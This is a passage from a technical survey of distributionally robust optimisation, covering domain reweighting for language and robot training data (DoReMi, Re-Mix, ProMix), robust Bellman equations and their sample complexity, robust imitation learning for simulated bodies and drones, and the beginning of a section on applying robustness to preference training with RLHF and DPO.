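Oren and colleagues used excess loss to train a robust language model, but in *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used it to choose data. They worked with The Pile, a text collection whose 22 domains include web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers. They first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on the collection's default proportions, then a proxy of the same size with group DRO on the excess loss. They averaged the domain weights over all the proxy's training steps and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on text sampled according to those averages. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

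The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of arXiv papers fell from 11% to 0.4%. A model trained on the new proportions had an average accuracy on five language tasks 6.5 percentage points higher than a model trained on the default proportions, and it reached that model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Its loss was lower in all 22 domains, even those that now supplied less text. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both require few examples, which leaves room for more text of intermediate difficulty. They also suggest that what the model learns from this text carries over to the other domains.

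Weighting domains by the proxy's loss alone favours the hardest text, and weighting them by the negative of the reference's loss alone favours the easiest. In tests, neither matched the accuracy gains from weighting by the excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference's.

Later comparisons were less favourable. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of text sources. None of the existing methods they tested, including DoReMi, consistently beat sampling every source equally. They showed that DoReMi's weight updates amount to assuming that text from one source lowers the loss only on that source. If programming forums also help a model learn code, for example, DoReMi does not increase their weight for that benefit. A survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), still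 counts sampling sources equally or in proportion to their size among the strong baselines.

### Re-Mix, step by step

Re-Mix, by Hejna and colleagues, adapts DoReMi to robot data. DoReMi did not work unchanged, because robot datasets record actions in different units and ranges and are small enough for a network to memorise. Re-Mix addresses these problems before and during the search for dataset weights.

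It begins by normalising the actions in each dataset separately, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. As in speech recognition, losses on different scales would otherwise distort the weights. Hejna and colleagues checked this with two domains made from Bridge V2, a dataset of demonstrations with a small robot arm. One domain kept the real actions, and the other replaced them with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. When they only rescaled the real actions to lie between −1 and 1, group DRO put 94.3% of the weight on the noise, because the real actions were smaller on average and so had smaller losses. With the correct normalisation, the noise received 15.8% of the weight.

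It is unclear which objective produced the second figure. The paper refers to the formula for plain group DRO, but it attributes the result to neither the policy nor the reference being able to fit the noise, and plain group DRO has no reference. A policy can predict real actions better than random ones of the same spread, so plain group DRO should have favoured the noise. A weight of 15.8% makes more sense if the test used excess loss. Either way, the test shows that the choice of units can decide which data a developer uses.

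The second step divides each dimension of the action into bins, so that the policy predicts a probability for each bin instead of a single number. This limits the effect of outliers. With squared error, one extreme movement can dominate a dataset's loss and make it look as though there is much left to learn. Bins also let the policy represent two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, where squared error would favour the average of the two.

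Hejna and colleagues next train the reference policy on all the data, in proportion to dataset size. If this policy memorised a dataset, its training loss there would fall to almost zero, and the excess loss would nearly equal the plain loss. They therefore compare training loss with loss on held-back demonstrations in every dataset, and keep the last version of the policy that has not overfitted any of them.

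At each step of the minimax search that follows, the algorithm uses group DRO's exponential update to raise the weights of datasets with a high excess loss, and trains the proxy on the reweighted loss. The search runs for as many steps as the reference training did and outputs the average of the weights over the run.

The last step is ordinary training on the resulting mixture. The final policy can be a different type of model from the proxy. Hejna and colleagues used a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a sequence of continuous movements.

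### Trials on real robots

The main test used 11 of the RT-X datasets, with about 350,000 demonstrations. Hejna and colleagues did not have the robots that produced the data, so they built their own set-ups with two kinds of arm, a WidowX and a Franka. Policies trained only on the pooled data failed on these set-ups, so the researchers added 25 demonstrations for each of a few local tasks. These additions made up 5% of every training mixture. They tested the policies on variations such as unfamiliar objects and new starting positions. Each policy received a picture of the goal, had up to 100 seconds, and made ten attempts at each task. The whole study included more than 500 attempts.

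Policies trained on the Re-Mix mixture had an average success rate 38 percentage points higher than those trained on size-proportional data, and 32 points higher than those trained with the RT-X experts' weights. With at most six tasks, each average comes from no more than 60 attempts, but a 32-point gap is still more than three times its standard error. The reported uncertainty covers variation between attempts, but not variation between training runs.

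| Dataset | Share by size | Experts' weight | Re-Mix weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 42.5% |
| Kuka | 24.9% | 25.1% | 12.1% |
| Bridge | 22.7% | 27.5% | 19.9% |
| Toto | 3.4% | 4.1% | 16.3% |
| Cable Routing | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Some of these changes are easy to justify. Robots collected the Kuka data autonomously, and their actions are probably of lower quality than a human operator's. Cable Routing is easy to fit, partly because the gripper never moves. The large increase for Toto is harder to defend. Hejna and colleagues attribute it to the dataset's unusual distribution of actions, which stays far from a bell curve even after normalisation, and they list Re-Mix's sensitivity to such distributions as a limitation. Toto also contains pouring motions similar to those needed to flip a bowl, one of the test tasks, and Re-Mix did particularly well on that task. Part of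 Re-Mix's advantage may therefore be luck, in that an oddly distributed dataset happened to suit the choice of tests. On another task, putting a pen in a cup, all the mixtures performed about equally.

Re-Mix made no notable difference when the researchers applied it to the 32 scenes of Bridge V2 and trained on the full dataset. They suggest the policy could fit every scene well anyway, so the proportion of data from each scene hardly mattered.

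The weights mattered more when Hejna and colleagues used them to cut the RT-X collection to a quarter of its size, removing the most data from datasets with low weights. Re-Mix kept 72% of a small UR5 arm dataset and 12% of Kuka, whereas the experts' weights kept 30% and 24%. The average success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points with Re-Mix and by more than 10 with the experts' weights. On a quarter of Bridge V2, Re-Mix also outperformed both removing data in proportion to size and using a method that discards typical images to increase variety.

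The precautions also proved necessary on these smaller sets. Taking the reference policy from 50,000 steps after the stopping point lowered success by more than 15% on average, and using continuous actions in the search gave much worse results than using binned actions.

A simulated task gives more direct evidence that Re-Mix can identify poor demonstrations. Six people recorded a total of 300 demonstrations of fitting a nut onto a peg, and the dataset labels two of these operators as better, two as okay and two as worse. Re-Mix raised the better pair's combined weight from 23% to 43% and lowered the worse pair's from 44% to 31%. A policy trained on a quarter of the data, selected using these weights, succeeded in 59 of 100 attempts, compared with 39 when data was removed in proportion to each operator's share of the dataset. However, slower operators produce longer recordings and so have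 a larger share by size. The study did not test weighting all six people equally, which would give each pair 33% and achieve most of the reduction for the worse pair without DRO.

### ProMix

*ProMix*, published in November, tests how much compute the method needs and whether its parts are necessary. Re-Mix trains its reference and proxy at about the size of the final policy. Sima and colleagues gave theirs only 15 million trainable parameters, then used the resulting weights to train policies with 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The search took 11 GPU-hours, 3 for the reference and 8 for the proxy. They put a full-scale search at 16 GPU-hours for the 50-million-parameter policy and 192 for the larger one, so the saving is substantial only for large policies. The 11 GPU-hours also exclude the runs used to choose the entropy coefficient from five candidates. Repeating the proxy run for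 each candidate would bring the total to 43 GPU-hours.

The data were about 9,500 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, divided into seven domains by robot and task. Sima and colleagues measured success on physical robots of the kind used in each domain. They used 15 held-out tasks with 20 trials each, and counted a trial as a success if the robot finished within 30 seconds without colliding or exceeding its joint limits. They averaged the results over the domains and over five training runs with different random seeds. The table gives results for the policies with 50 million parameters. The last column was calculated for this report from the paper's averages, which count all seven domains equally.

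| Mixture | Average success | Worst domain | Peg insertion | Wiping and mug tasks, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 64.1% | 47.2% | 47.2% | about 75% |
| Equal weights | 68.4% | 51.4% | 51.4% | about 80% |
| Hand-tuned | 70.3% | 54.6% | 54.6% | about 81% |
| Re-Mix (reimplemented) | 74.8% | 65.4% | 65.4% | about 80% |
| ProMix | 76.2% | 68.5% | 72.3% | about 75% |

ProMix raised average success by 7.8 points compared with equal weights, and success in the worst domain by 17.1 points. But success in the two domains with the most demonstrations, table wiping and handling mugs, fell by more than 5 points on average, and one of them became the worst domain. Sima and colleagues regard ProMix and Re-Mix as equally good on average because the 1.4-point difference between them is within the uncertainty.

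The 38-point gain in the original Re-Mix trials was over size-proportional sampling, the weakest mixture in the table. The reimplemented Re-Mix beat that baseline by 10.7 points, and weighting the domains equally was enough to gain 4.3 of those points.

Sima and colleagues then removed the reference model and the entropy term separately. The entropy term spreads the weight in the same way as the KL penalty in speech pretraining, so a domain with excess loss $g_i$ gets weight proportional to $e^{g_i/\lambda}$. ProMix uses $\lambda=0.1$. In the example with datasets A and B, where the excess losses are 0 and 0.10, B then gets 73% of the weight instead of all of it. If the adversary used plain losses with the same $\lambda$, A would get 95%.

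| Version | Average success | Worst domain | Effective number of domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.2% | 68.5% | 3.5 |
| Without reference model | 72.4% | 54.2% | 2.3 |
| Without entropy term | 73.8% | 48.7% | 1.4 |

The effective number of domains is the exponential of the reported entropy, and would be 7 if all the weights were equal. Without the reference model, the weights kept moving towards one domain, even though this version ran for 50% more steps and retained the entropy term. Without the entropy term, the weights collapsed onto one domain within about 25,000 steps, and success in the worst domain was lower than with equal weights. Excess loss improves the choice of which domains to favour, but something else must therefore stop the adversary from giving the others too little weight.

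### Deciding which data to collect

A developer might also use the weights to decide which new demonstrations to record. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) tested Re-Mix for this purpose in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*. Each group was a set of demonstrations that varied one factor, such as lighting, camera position or table height. They ran DRO on an initial dataset, collected new demonstrations in proportion to the weights, and retrained the policy.

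On five simulated tasks with 100 new demonstrations, average success was 47.2% with Re-Mix and 55.4% when the demonstrations were divided equally among the factors. Re-Mix did slightly better than equal division on two tasks, but when the task was to pull a cube with a tool, it succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 56.6% for equal division. In experiments with a real robot, Re-Mix weighted the factors nearly equally for two towel-folding tasks. For putting a computer mouse in a drawer, it gave too little weight to lighting and table texture, the factors that mattered.

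The best method in the study measured the benefit of data directly. Zha and colleagues trained policies with different amounts of data for each pair of factors, fitted a curve to the success rates, and collected more data where the curve predicted the largest gain. This method reached 66.9%. Excess loss shows where a proxy model trails a reference model trained on the same demonstrations, but not how much new demonstrations would help. For example, a policy may fit all its demonstrations under bright lamps and still fail in dim light.

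### What remains of the worst-case guarantee

If a model's largest excess loss over the groups is $\varepsilon$, its loss on any mixture of them exceeds the reference's loss by at most $\varepsilon$. In DoReMi, Re-Mix and ProMix, this bound applies to the proxy, which the developer throws away. The final policy minimises the average $\sum_i p_iL_i(\theta)$ for fixed weights $p_i$. Since losses are non-negative, all that follows for a single dataset is

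$$L_i(\theta)\ \le\ \frac{1}{p_i}\sum_j p_jL_j(\theta).$$

The loss can be up to about six times the average for Toto, which has 16.3% of the Re-Mix weight, and up to 500 times the average for Cable Routing, which has 0.2%.

Theory gives some reason to expect more than this. When losses are convex, training with the right fixed group weights can match group DRO. Słowik and Bottou proved a weaker result that also covers neural networks. Under mild conditions, a solution of the group DRO problem is a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of ordinary training on some fixed mixture of the groups. This remains true when the objective subtracts a constant from each group's loss, as excess loss does. But the point may not be a minimum, so ordinary training could move away from it.

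The right weights also depend on the model. Re-Mix finds its weights using a policy that predicts binned actions, then uses them to train one that generates continuous movements. ProMix applies its weights to a policy more than 400 times as large as the one used to find them. Chen, Miao and colleagues point out that such methods assume a mixture that is good for the proxy, the model used to find the weights, is also good for the main model. This assumption is at best approximately true. When Xie and colleagues repeated the search on The Pile with a proxy of 1 billion parameters, a different collection of web text received the largest increase in weight.

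A method can improve the worst case in practice even without the guarantee. Xie and colleagues compared the robust proxy with a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way on data sampled according to the proxy's domain weights. The table shows each model's loss in the worst of the 22 text domains.

| Parameters | Ordinary training, default mixture | Robust proxy | Ordinary training, DoReMi mixture |
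|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.19 |
| 1 billion | 1.94 | 2.11 | 1.92 |

At both sizes, a model trained normally on the new mixture had a lower worst-domain loss than the proxy model, which was trained to minimise that loss. The larger proxy also did worse than the model trained on the default mixture. Xie and colleagues suspect that multiplying the losses by weights that change during training makes large models harder to train than sampling the data in fixed proportions does.

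Even a guarantee on a robot policy's loss would not guarantee success. The loss measures how well the policy predicts a demonstrator's next action, and a small error early in a task can put the gripper where no demonstrator ever had it. The bound also covers only mixtures of the recorded datasets, so it would not apply to a new gripper or to changes in how the robot responds to commands. The 68.5% for ProMix's worst domain was measured on particular tasks with a policy of 50 million parameters, so a developer who needs a minimum success rate for another policy has to test that policy in every domain.

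## Control policies when the environment changes

A control policy influences the situations that arise next. If a walking robot's motor weakens, the robot may stumble and have to act from positions it rarely reached in training. Reweighting recorded demonstrations does not prepare a policy for this. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how to act over many steps, has a form of DRO suited to the problem. Its uncertainty set contains different ways the environment might respond to each action.

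### The robust Bellman equation

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. In state $s$ the policy chooses an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The value $V(s)$ is the expected discounted total of rewards from $s$ onwards. Under the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation,

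$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

A planner who knows the value of every state can therefore choose well by looking one step ahead.

In 2005 Garud Iyengar and, in a separate paper, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui extended this equation to planners who know only that the transition probabilities lie in a set. The result is a robust Markov decision process. With $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ for the set of plausible distributions over the next state, the robust Bellman equation is

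$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{Q\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}Q(s')\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

The adversary now minimises value instead of maximising loss. To solve the equation, a planner can set every state's value to zero and then repeatedly apply the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, every value is within 0.01 of the solution after 66 rounds.

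Duality keeps each round cheap, as it does for losses. For a total variation set of radius $\rho$, the inner minimum equals

$$\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\min(V,\alpha)\big]-\rho\,(\alpha-V_{\min})\Big\},$$

where $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state and $\alpha$ ranges from the lowest value to the highest. The planner has to search over only one number for each state and action.

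### One decision under different sets

Suppose a risky action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a worthless state otherwise, while a safe action always leads to a state worth 8. If we ignore immediate rewards and discounting, the risky action is worth 9 in the nominal model, so an ordinary planner chooses it. The table sets each adversary's radius so that it can raise the risky action's probability of failure from 10% to 30%. For KL, the radius is $0.7\log(0.7/0.9)+0.3\log(0.3/0.1)\approx0.154$.

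| | Nominal | KL, radius 0.154 | Chi-squared, radius 0.444 | Total variation, radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Safe action | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Choice | Risky | Safe | Safe | Risky |

The safe action has a single outcome, so the KL and chi-squared adversaries, which can only reweight existing outcomes, cannot change its value. The total variation adversary can move a fifth of the probability to the worthless state, which lowers the safe action's value to $0.8\times8=6.4$.

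The result under total variation also depends on how the distance is defined. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, point out that earlier studies used a definition that implicitly excluded outcomes absent from the nominal model. Under that definition, the safe action keeps its value of 8 and is chosen. The right choice of set depends on why the nominal model shows no failures for the safe action. The KL set is adequate if engineers have good reason to think that the action cannot fail, but it gives no protection against a kind of failure that the simulator leaves out.

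The sets also differ greatly in how probable they allow a rare failure to become. The next table shows the highest probability of failure that each adversary can create at the same radii.

| Nominal probability of failure | KL | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.01% | 3.2% | 0.7% | 20% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

Some practical problems consist of single decisions. For example, a website uses a visitor's details to pick an advertisement and observes whether the visitor clicks, and its choice does not affect who arrives next. This is a contextual bandit problem. A robust policy earns a good average reward even if the mix of visitors, or their responses, differs from the recorded data. Nian Si and co-authors developed a method for learning such policies with a KL set and applied it to real voting data. The adversary's changes do not build up from one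 step to the next in a bandit problem, unlike in a longer task.

### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation assumes rectangularity, meaning that the adversary chooses the transition probabilities for each state and action independently. The planner can then solve each inner minimum separately. But real changes often have a common cause. A heavier load affects all of a robot arm's movements, while a rectangular set also includes environments where the load is heavy when the arm rises and light when it falls.

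Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a shop that orders stock before it knows demand. Under rectangularity, the adversary can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one, even though customers don't know what the shop ordered. Suppose the probability of high demand is between 30% and 70%, and the profits are as follows.

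| | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Large order | 10 | 0 |
| Small order | 2 | 8 |

A rectangular adversary sets the probability of high demand to 30% for the large order, making it worth 3, and to 70% for the small order, making it worth 3.8. The shop therefore places the small order. Choosing at random between the orders would only give it an average of 3 and 3.8.

A weaker assumption, S-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately for each state but not for each action. Demand then has the same distribution whatever the shop orders. If the shop places the large order with probability 3/8, its expected profit is 5 for every probability of high demand. Planning under the full assumption misses this policy, which guarantees almost a third more. S-rectangular problems may need random choices like this one, whereas under full rectangularity some deterministic policy is always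 optimal.

Wang and colleagues worked out when the robust Bellman equation gives the true worst-case value. They varied what the controller and the adversary remember, whether the controller may randomise, and the shape of the uncertainty set. The equation holds in 31 of the 36 combinations in their tables, including all nine with full rectangularity. In the remaining five, the controller could learn something about the adversary from experience. For example, if the environment is unknown but never changes, a policy with a memory may be able to identify it and adapt. A policy from the robust Bellman equation uses only the current state, so it does not become less cautious with experience.

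### How much data robustness requires

A learner has to estimate the nominal transition probabilities before it can guard against changes in them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the robust problem needs more data than the ordinary one. They assumed a simulator that can start from any state and try any action. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a tolerated error of $\varepsilon$ in the policy's value, ordinary learning needs about

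$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. It is 100 when $\gamma=0.99$.

For a total variation set of radius $\sigma$, Shi and colleagues proved that the necessary number is about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\ \sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Robust learning here never needs more data than ordinary learning, and with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.2$ it needs a twentieth as much. It needs less because the adversary can move a fifth of the probability to the worst state at every step, whatever state the system is in. Robust values therefore differ by at most about 5 between states, while ordinary values can differ by up to 100, and values in a smaller range are easier to estimate.

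This saving comes with a more short-sighted objective. If the worst state is worthless and permanent, the system has an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$) of avoiding it for ten steps, so the planner gives little weight to anything further ahead. A radius that seems moderate for one decision can be extremely pessimistic for a long task.

Learning with chi-squared sets can require far more data than ordinary learning. At a radius of about 1, Shi and colleagues found that the requirement grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon instead of the third, which means about 100 times as much data when $\gamma=0.99$. Rare events help explain the difference. A chi-squared adversary with radius 1 can raise a failure probability of $p$ to $p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so one failure in 10,000 attempts becomes about one in 100. A learner that tries the action 1,000 times will probably see no failures and estimate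 the worst-case probability as zero instead of 1%. Under total variation, missing these failures changes the worst-case probability by only 0.01 percentage points.

KL sets are even more sensitive to rare events, as the table of failure probabilities showed. *Distributionally Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the data needed for problems with continuous states, such as positions and speeds. The bound for KL sets grows exponentially with the effective horizon, while the bounds for total variation and chi-squared sets grow only as a power of it. Because these are upper bounds, KL sets may need less data than this.

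### States that training never reaches

Many systems learn by acting in one training environment. They cannot start from an arbitrary state and encounter only the states their actions lead to. Lu and colleagues proved that robust learning can be impossible under these conditions, however long training lasts.

Their example has a good state, which pays 1 per step, and a bad state, which pays nothing. Each episode has three steps and begins in the good state. In training, the good state always leads back to itself. From the bad state, one of two actions returns to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a lower probability $q$. The learner never visits the bad state in training, so it never finds out which action is better. In deployment, a total variation adversary of radius $\rho$ can, with probability $\rho$, send the system to the bad state, where the choice of action matters.

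A policy that prefers the wrong action loses $\rho\,(p-q)$ of worst-case reward per episode. With $\rho=0.2$, $p=0.9$ and $q=0.3$, that is 0.12. A learner that guesses loses 0.06 on average, however many episodes it trains for.

Making the bad state very hard to reach, rather than impossible, does not help much. Lu and colleagues consider a version in which the good state leads to the bad one with probability $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is the length of an episode. For a 30-step episode, this is about one in a billion. A simulator that can start in the bad state removes the difficulty, and so does a recorded dataset that covers that state well.

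Lu and colleagues also found that learning by interaction works when the worst state has a robust value of exactly zero. This is true, for example, if some failures are permanent and the system earns no reward after them. The adversary then sends the system to a state where its actions make no difference, so the learner has nothing to discover there. The condition fails in the example above because the system can recover from the bad state.

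When the condition holds, the total variation problem can be rewritten using only observed outcomes. The worst-case value over a set of radius $\rho$ equals $1-\rho$ times the worst case over distributions that give no outcome more than $1/(1-\rho)$ times its nominal probability. In the earlier decision, $\rho=0.2$, so no outcome can have more than 1.25 times its nominal probability. The risky action's probability of failure can therefore rise from 10% to 12.5%, which makes its worst-case value $0.8\times8.75=7$. The safe action's worst-case value is $0.8\times8=6.4$. Both values match the direct calculation.

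Using this result, Lu and colleagues designed an algorithm that deliberately explores actions whose robust value is still uncertain. The number of episodes it needs is about

$$\min\{H,\,1/\rho\}\,\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For episodes of 100 steps and a radius of 0.2, this is a twentieth of what the same formula gives without robustness. They applied it to stock-keeping under changing demand, adding a permanent emergency state to satisfy the condition. The condition is less natural for a robot that can get up after a fall. It needs a policy for getting up, but it may never have fallen in training.

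*Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) avoids the condition by using chi-squared and KL sets. These sets exclude transitions that never occur in training, so the impossible case does not arise, but the policy has no guarantee against such transitions.

Learning still takes a lot of data when some transitions are rare. For KL sets, Ghosh and colleagues proved that the data any algorithm needs must grow in inverse proportion to the smallest positive transition probability under the best robust policy. The amount they proved sufficient for their own algorithm includes a further factor of $e^{2H^2}$, which is about 66 million for a three-step episode. Their lower bound does not include this factor, so it may come from the proof rather than from the difficulty of the problem. They tested the algorithms on two small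 standard problems, a gambling game and a walk across a frozen lake.

### Simulated machines with altered physics

The control experiments described here test whether these sets help with physical changes, and all of them ran in simulation. Ramesh and colleagues used three standard tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and reaching for a target with a two-joint arm. They trained policies under normal conditions and then changed the physics. For the cart, they increased the driving force by up to 300% and varied gravity from zero to twice its normal strength. They also changed the pendulum's length and the stiffness of the arm's joints.

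The method first learns a statistical model of how the machine moves. At each step it queries the simulator at the state and action where the model's predictions are most uncertain. It then computes a robust policy from training data generated by the learned model, so it needs few queries to the original simulator.

| Task | Simulator queries with the learned model | Simulator queries for robust training without it |
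|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 1,010,000 |
| Pole on a cart | 150 | 225,000,000 |
| Two-joint arm | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |

Over 20 test episodes for each change, the policies from the learned model performed about as well as robust policies trained with the original simulator. They generally did better than non-robust policies as the changes grew larger. The worst-case objective may not explain all of this advantage, because a non-robust method that also learned from a fixed dataset tended to withstand the changes better than non-robust methods that trained or planned by interacting with the simulator. The robust policies still generally did better under large changes when compared with ordinary training on the same data, which is the fairest comparison.

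The theory in the same paper shows how hard it is to translate a physical change into a radius. It assumes that the next state is a predictable value plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$ in each direction. If a longer pendulum shifts the predictable value by $\delta$, the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is $\delta^2/(2s^2)$, so a radius of 0.154 covers shifts of up to $0.55s$. If a simulator has almost no noise, the same radius covers almost no change in the physics, for the same reason that the KL adversary could not affect the safe action.

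### Learning only from demonstrations

Developers who imitate an expert may have neither a reward function nor a simulator. Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, train a policy from recordings made in a single environment so that it continues to work when the dynamics change. Write $\pi_D$ for the expert's policy and $d_T$ for how often the expert would visit each state if the dynamics were $T$. The objective is

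$$\min_\pi\ \max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_T}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi_D(\cdot\mid s))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of plausible dynamics and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two policies differ. The adversary changes the dynamics so that the expert would spend more time in states where the learner imitates it badly.

No one can sample from the changed dynamics, so Agrawal and colleagues reweight the recorded transitions instead. A small change at each step can greatly change which transitions the expert experiences. If the next-state probabilities change by at most $\rho'$ in total variation, the distribution of transitions changes by at most $\rho'/(1-\gamma)$. With $\rho'=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this limit is 1, the largest value that total variation can take, so it does not restrict the distribution at all.

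An unrestricted adversary could also choose weights that no physical system would produce, such as many departures from a state that the expert seldom reaches. An earlier method, distributionally robust behaviour cloning, allows this. Agrawal and colleagues rule it out with a balance equation. With $d(s,a,s')$ for the discounted frequency of moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, and $\mu(s)$ for the probability of starting in $s$, it requires that

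$$\sum_{a,s'}d(s,a,s')=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a}d(\tilde s,\tilde a,s).$$

The weights on the recordings must make the number of departures from each state equal the number of starts there plus the number of arrivals. A full version of this condition also keeps the expert's choice of actions in each state unchanged. Training alternates between finding the weights that satisfy the condition and make the policy perform worst, and improving the policy on the reweighted recordings.

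Agrawal and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a running "half-cheetah". They varied gravity, joint stiffness, damping, friction and the range of the motors, and averaged the reward over 100 runs for each setting. With plain imitation, the reward fell sharply on all four bodies. It fell more slowly with the earlier robust method, and the new method lost the least on the ant, hopper and walker. On the half-cheetah, the new method did best when stiffness changed, but its reward fell faster than the earlier method's when damping or friction increased.

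Agrawal and colleagues attribute this last result to tuning. They chose one radius and learning rate on the ant and used them for every body, whereas the earlier method had separate settings for each. Preliminary retuning largely closed the gap. The successes on the hopper and walker are more impressive because the method was not tuned for them, but the result also shows that a radius suited to one body can fail on another.

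The objective rewards the learner for doing what the expert would do, and the expert learned to move under normal conditions. If a weaker motor requires a different gait, a learner that imitates the expert perfectly will still use the old one, and tuning cannot remove this limitation.

### Using a controller to enforce the radius

These methods require the developer to guess how far the environment may change. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) instead adds a second controller that limits the change, and uses that limit as the radius of the ambiguity set. Its case study is a simulated drone that must perform a task in an uncertain environment while avoiding unsafe regions.

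During flight, the second controller predicts the drone's state from the nominal model and estimates the disturbance from the difference between the predicted and measured states. It then adds a smoothed correction to the policy's command. Earlier work had proved that, under certain assumptions about the drone and the disturbance, this keeps the distribution of the drone's states within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the nominal distribution. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan enlarge that distance to allow for random noise, then train the policy for the worst distribution within that distance of each point on the expert's path.

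A Wasserstein set matters here because the expert's path is a single recorded sequence of states, and a KL set around a single state contains only that state. A Wasserstein set of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution whose root-mean-square distance from the state is at most $\rho$, so the policy also learns to act near the path.

This raises the question of what the expert would do at points it never visited. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan estimate the answer from the expert's action at the nearest recorded state $x$ and the rate at which that action changes with position. For a nearby state $y$, the simplest estimate is

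$$\pi_*(y)\approx\pi_*(x)+J(x)\,(y-x),$$

where $\pi_*$ is the expert's policy and $J$ is the matrix of its derivatives. The policy learns to match the derivatives as well as the actions, which also helps to stop small imitation errors from building up. An expert that is itself a computer program can supply the derivatives, but recordings of a human pilot do not contain them.

The method builds on DRIP, a layered design that combined derivative matching with the same kind of correcting controller, and adds the worst-case training and a safety term. Its radius is only as reliable as the disturbance model, which assumes that unknown forces act through the same channels as the drone's controls. A sideways gust that the rotors cannot directly oppose violates this assumption and could push the drone outside the region for which the policy was trained.

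## Training on human preferences

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model on these choices. The model may later receive different prompts or serve people with different preferences, so several groups have applied DRO to this stage of training.

### From pairwise choices to a trained model

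The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has an unknown reward $r(x,y)$, and a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. If one response's reward is higher by 2, people choose it 88% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this assumption in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model $\hat r$ that gives high probability to the choices people made. They then train the language model, here called the policy $\pi$, to solve

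$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. The best policy for the objective above multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales. The reward therefore equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the difference in reward is the margin

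$$m=\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big],$$

and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. It starts at 0.69, since the policy and the reference are then the same, and falls to 0.13 for a margin of 2. DPO is ordinary supervised learning on a list of comparisons, so a developer can apply DRO to its loss directly.

### What can differ in use

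A covariate shift occurs when the prompts change but people's judgement of any given pair of responses stays the same, as when a model trained on casual conversation starts to receive programming questions. If people's preferences change, so that they judge the same pair differently, this is called a concept shift.

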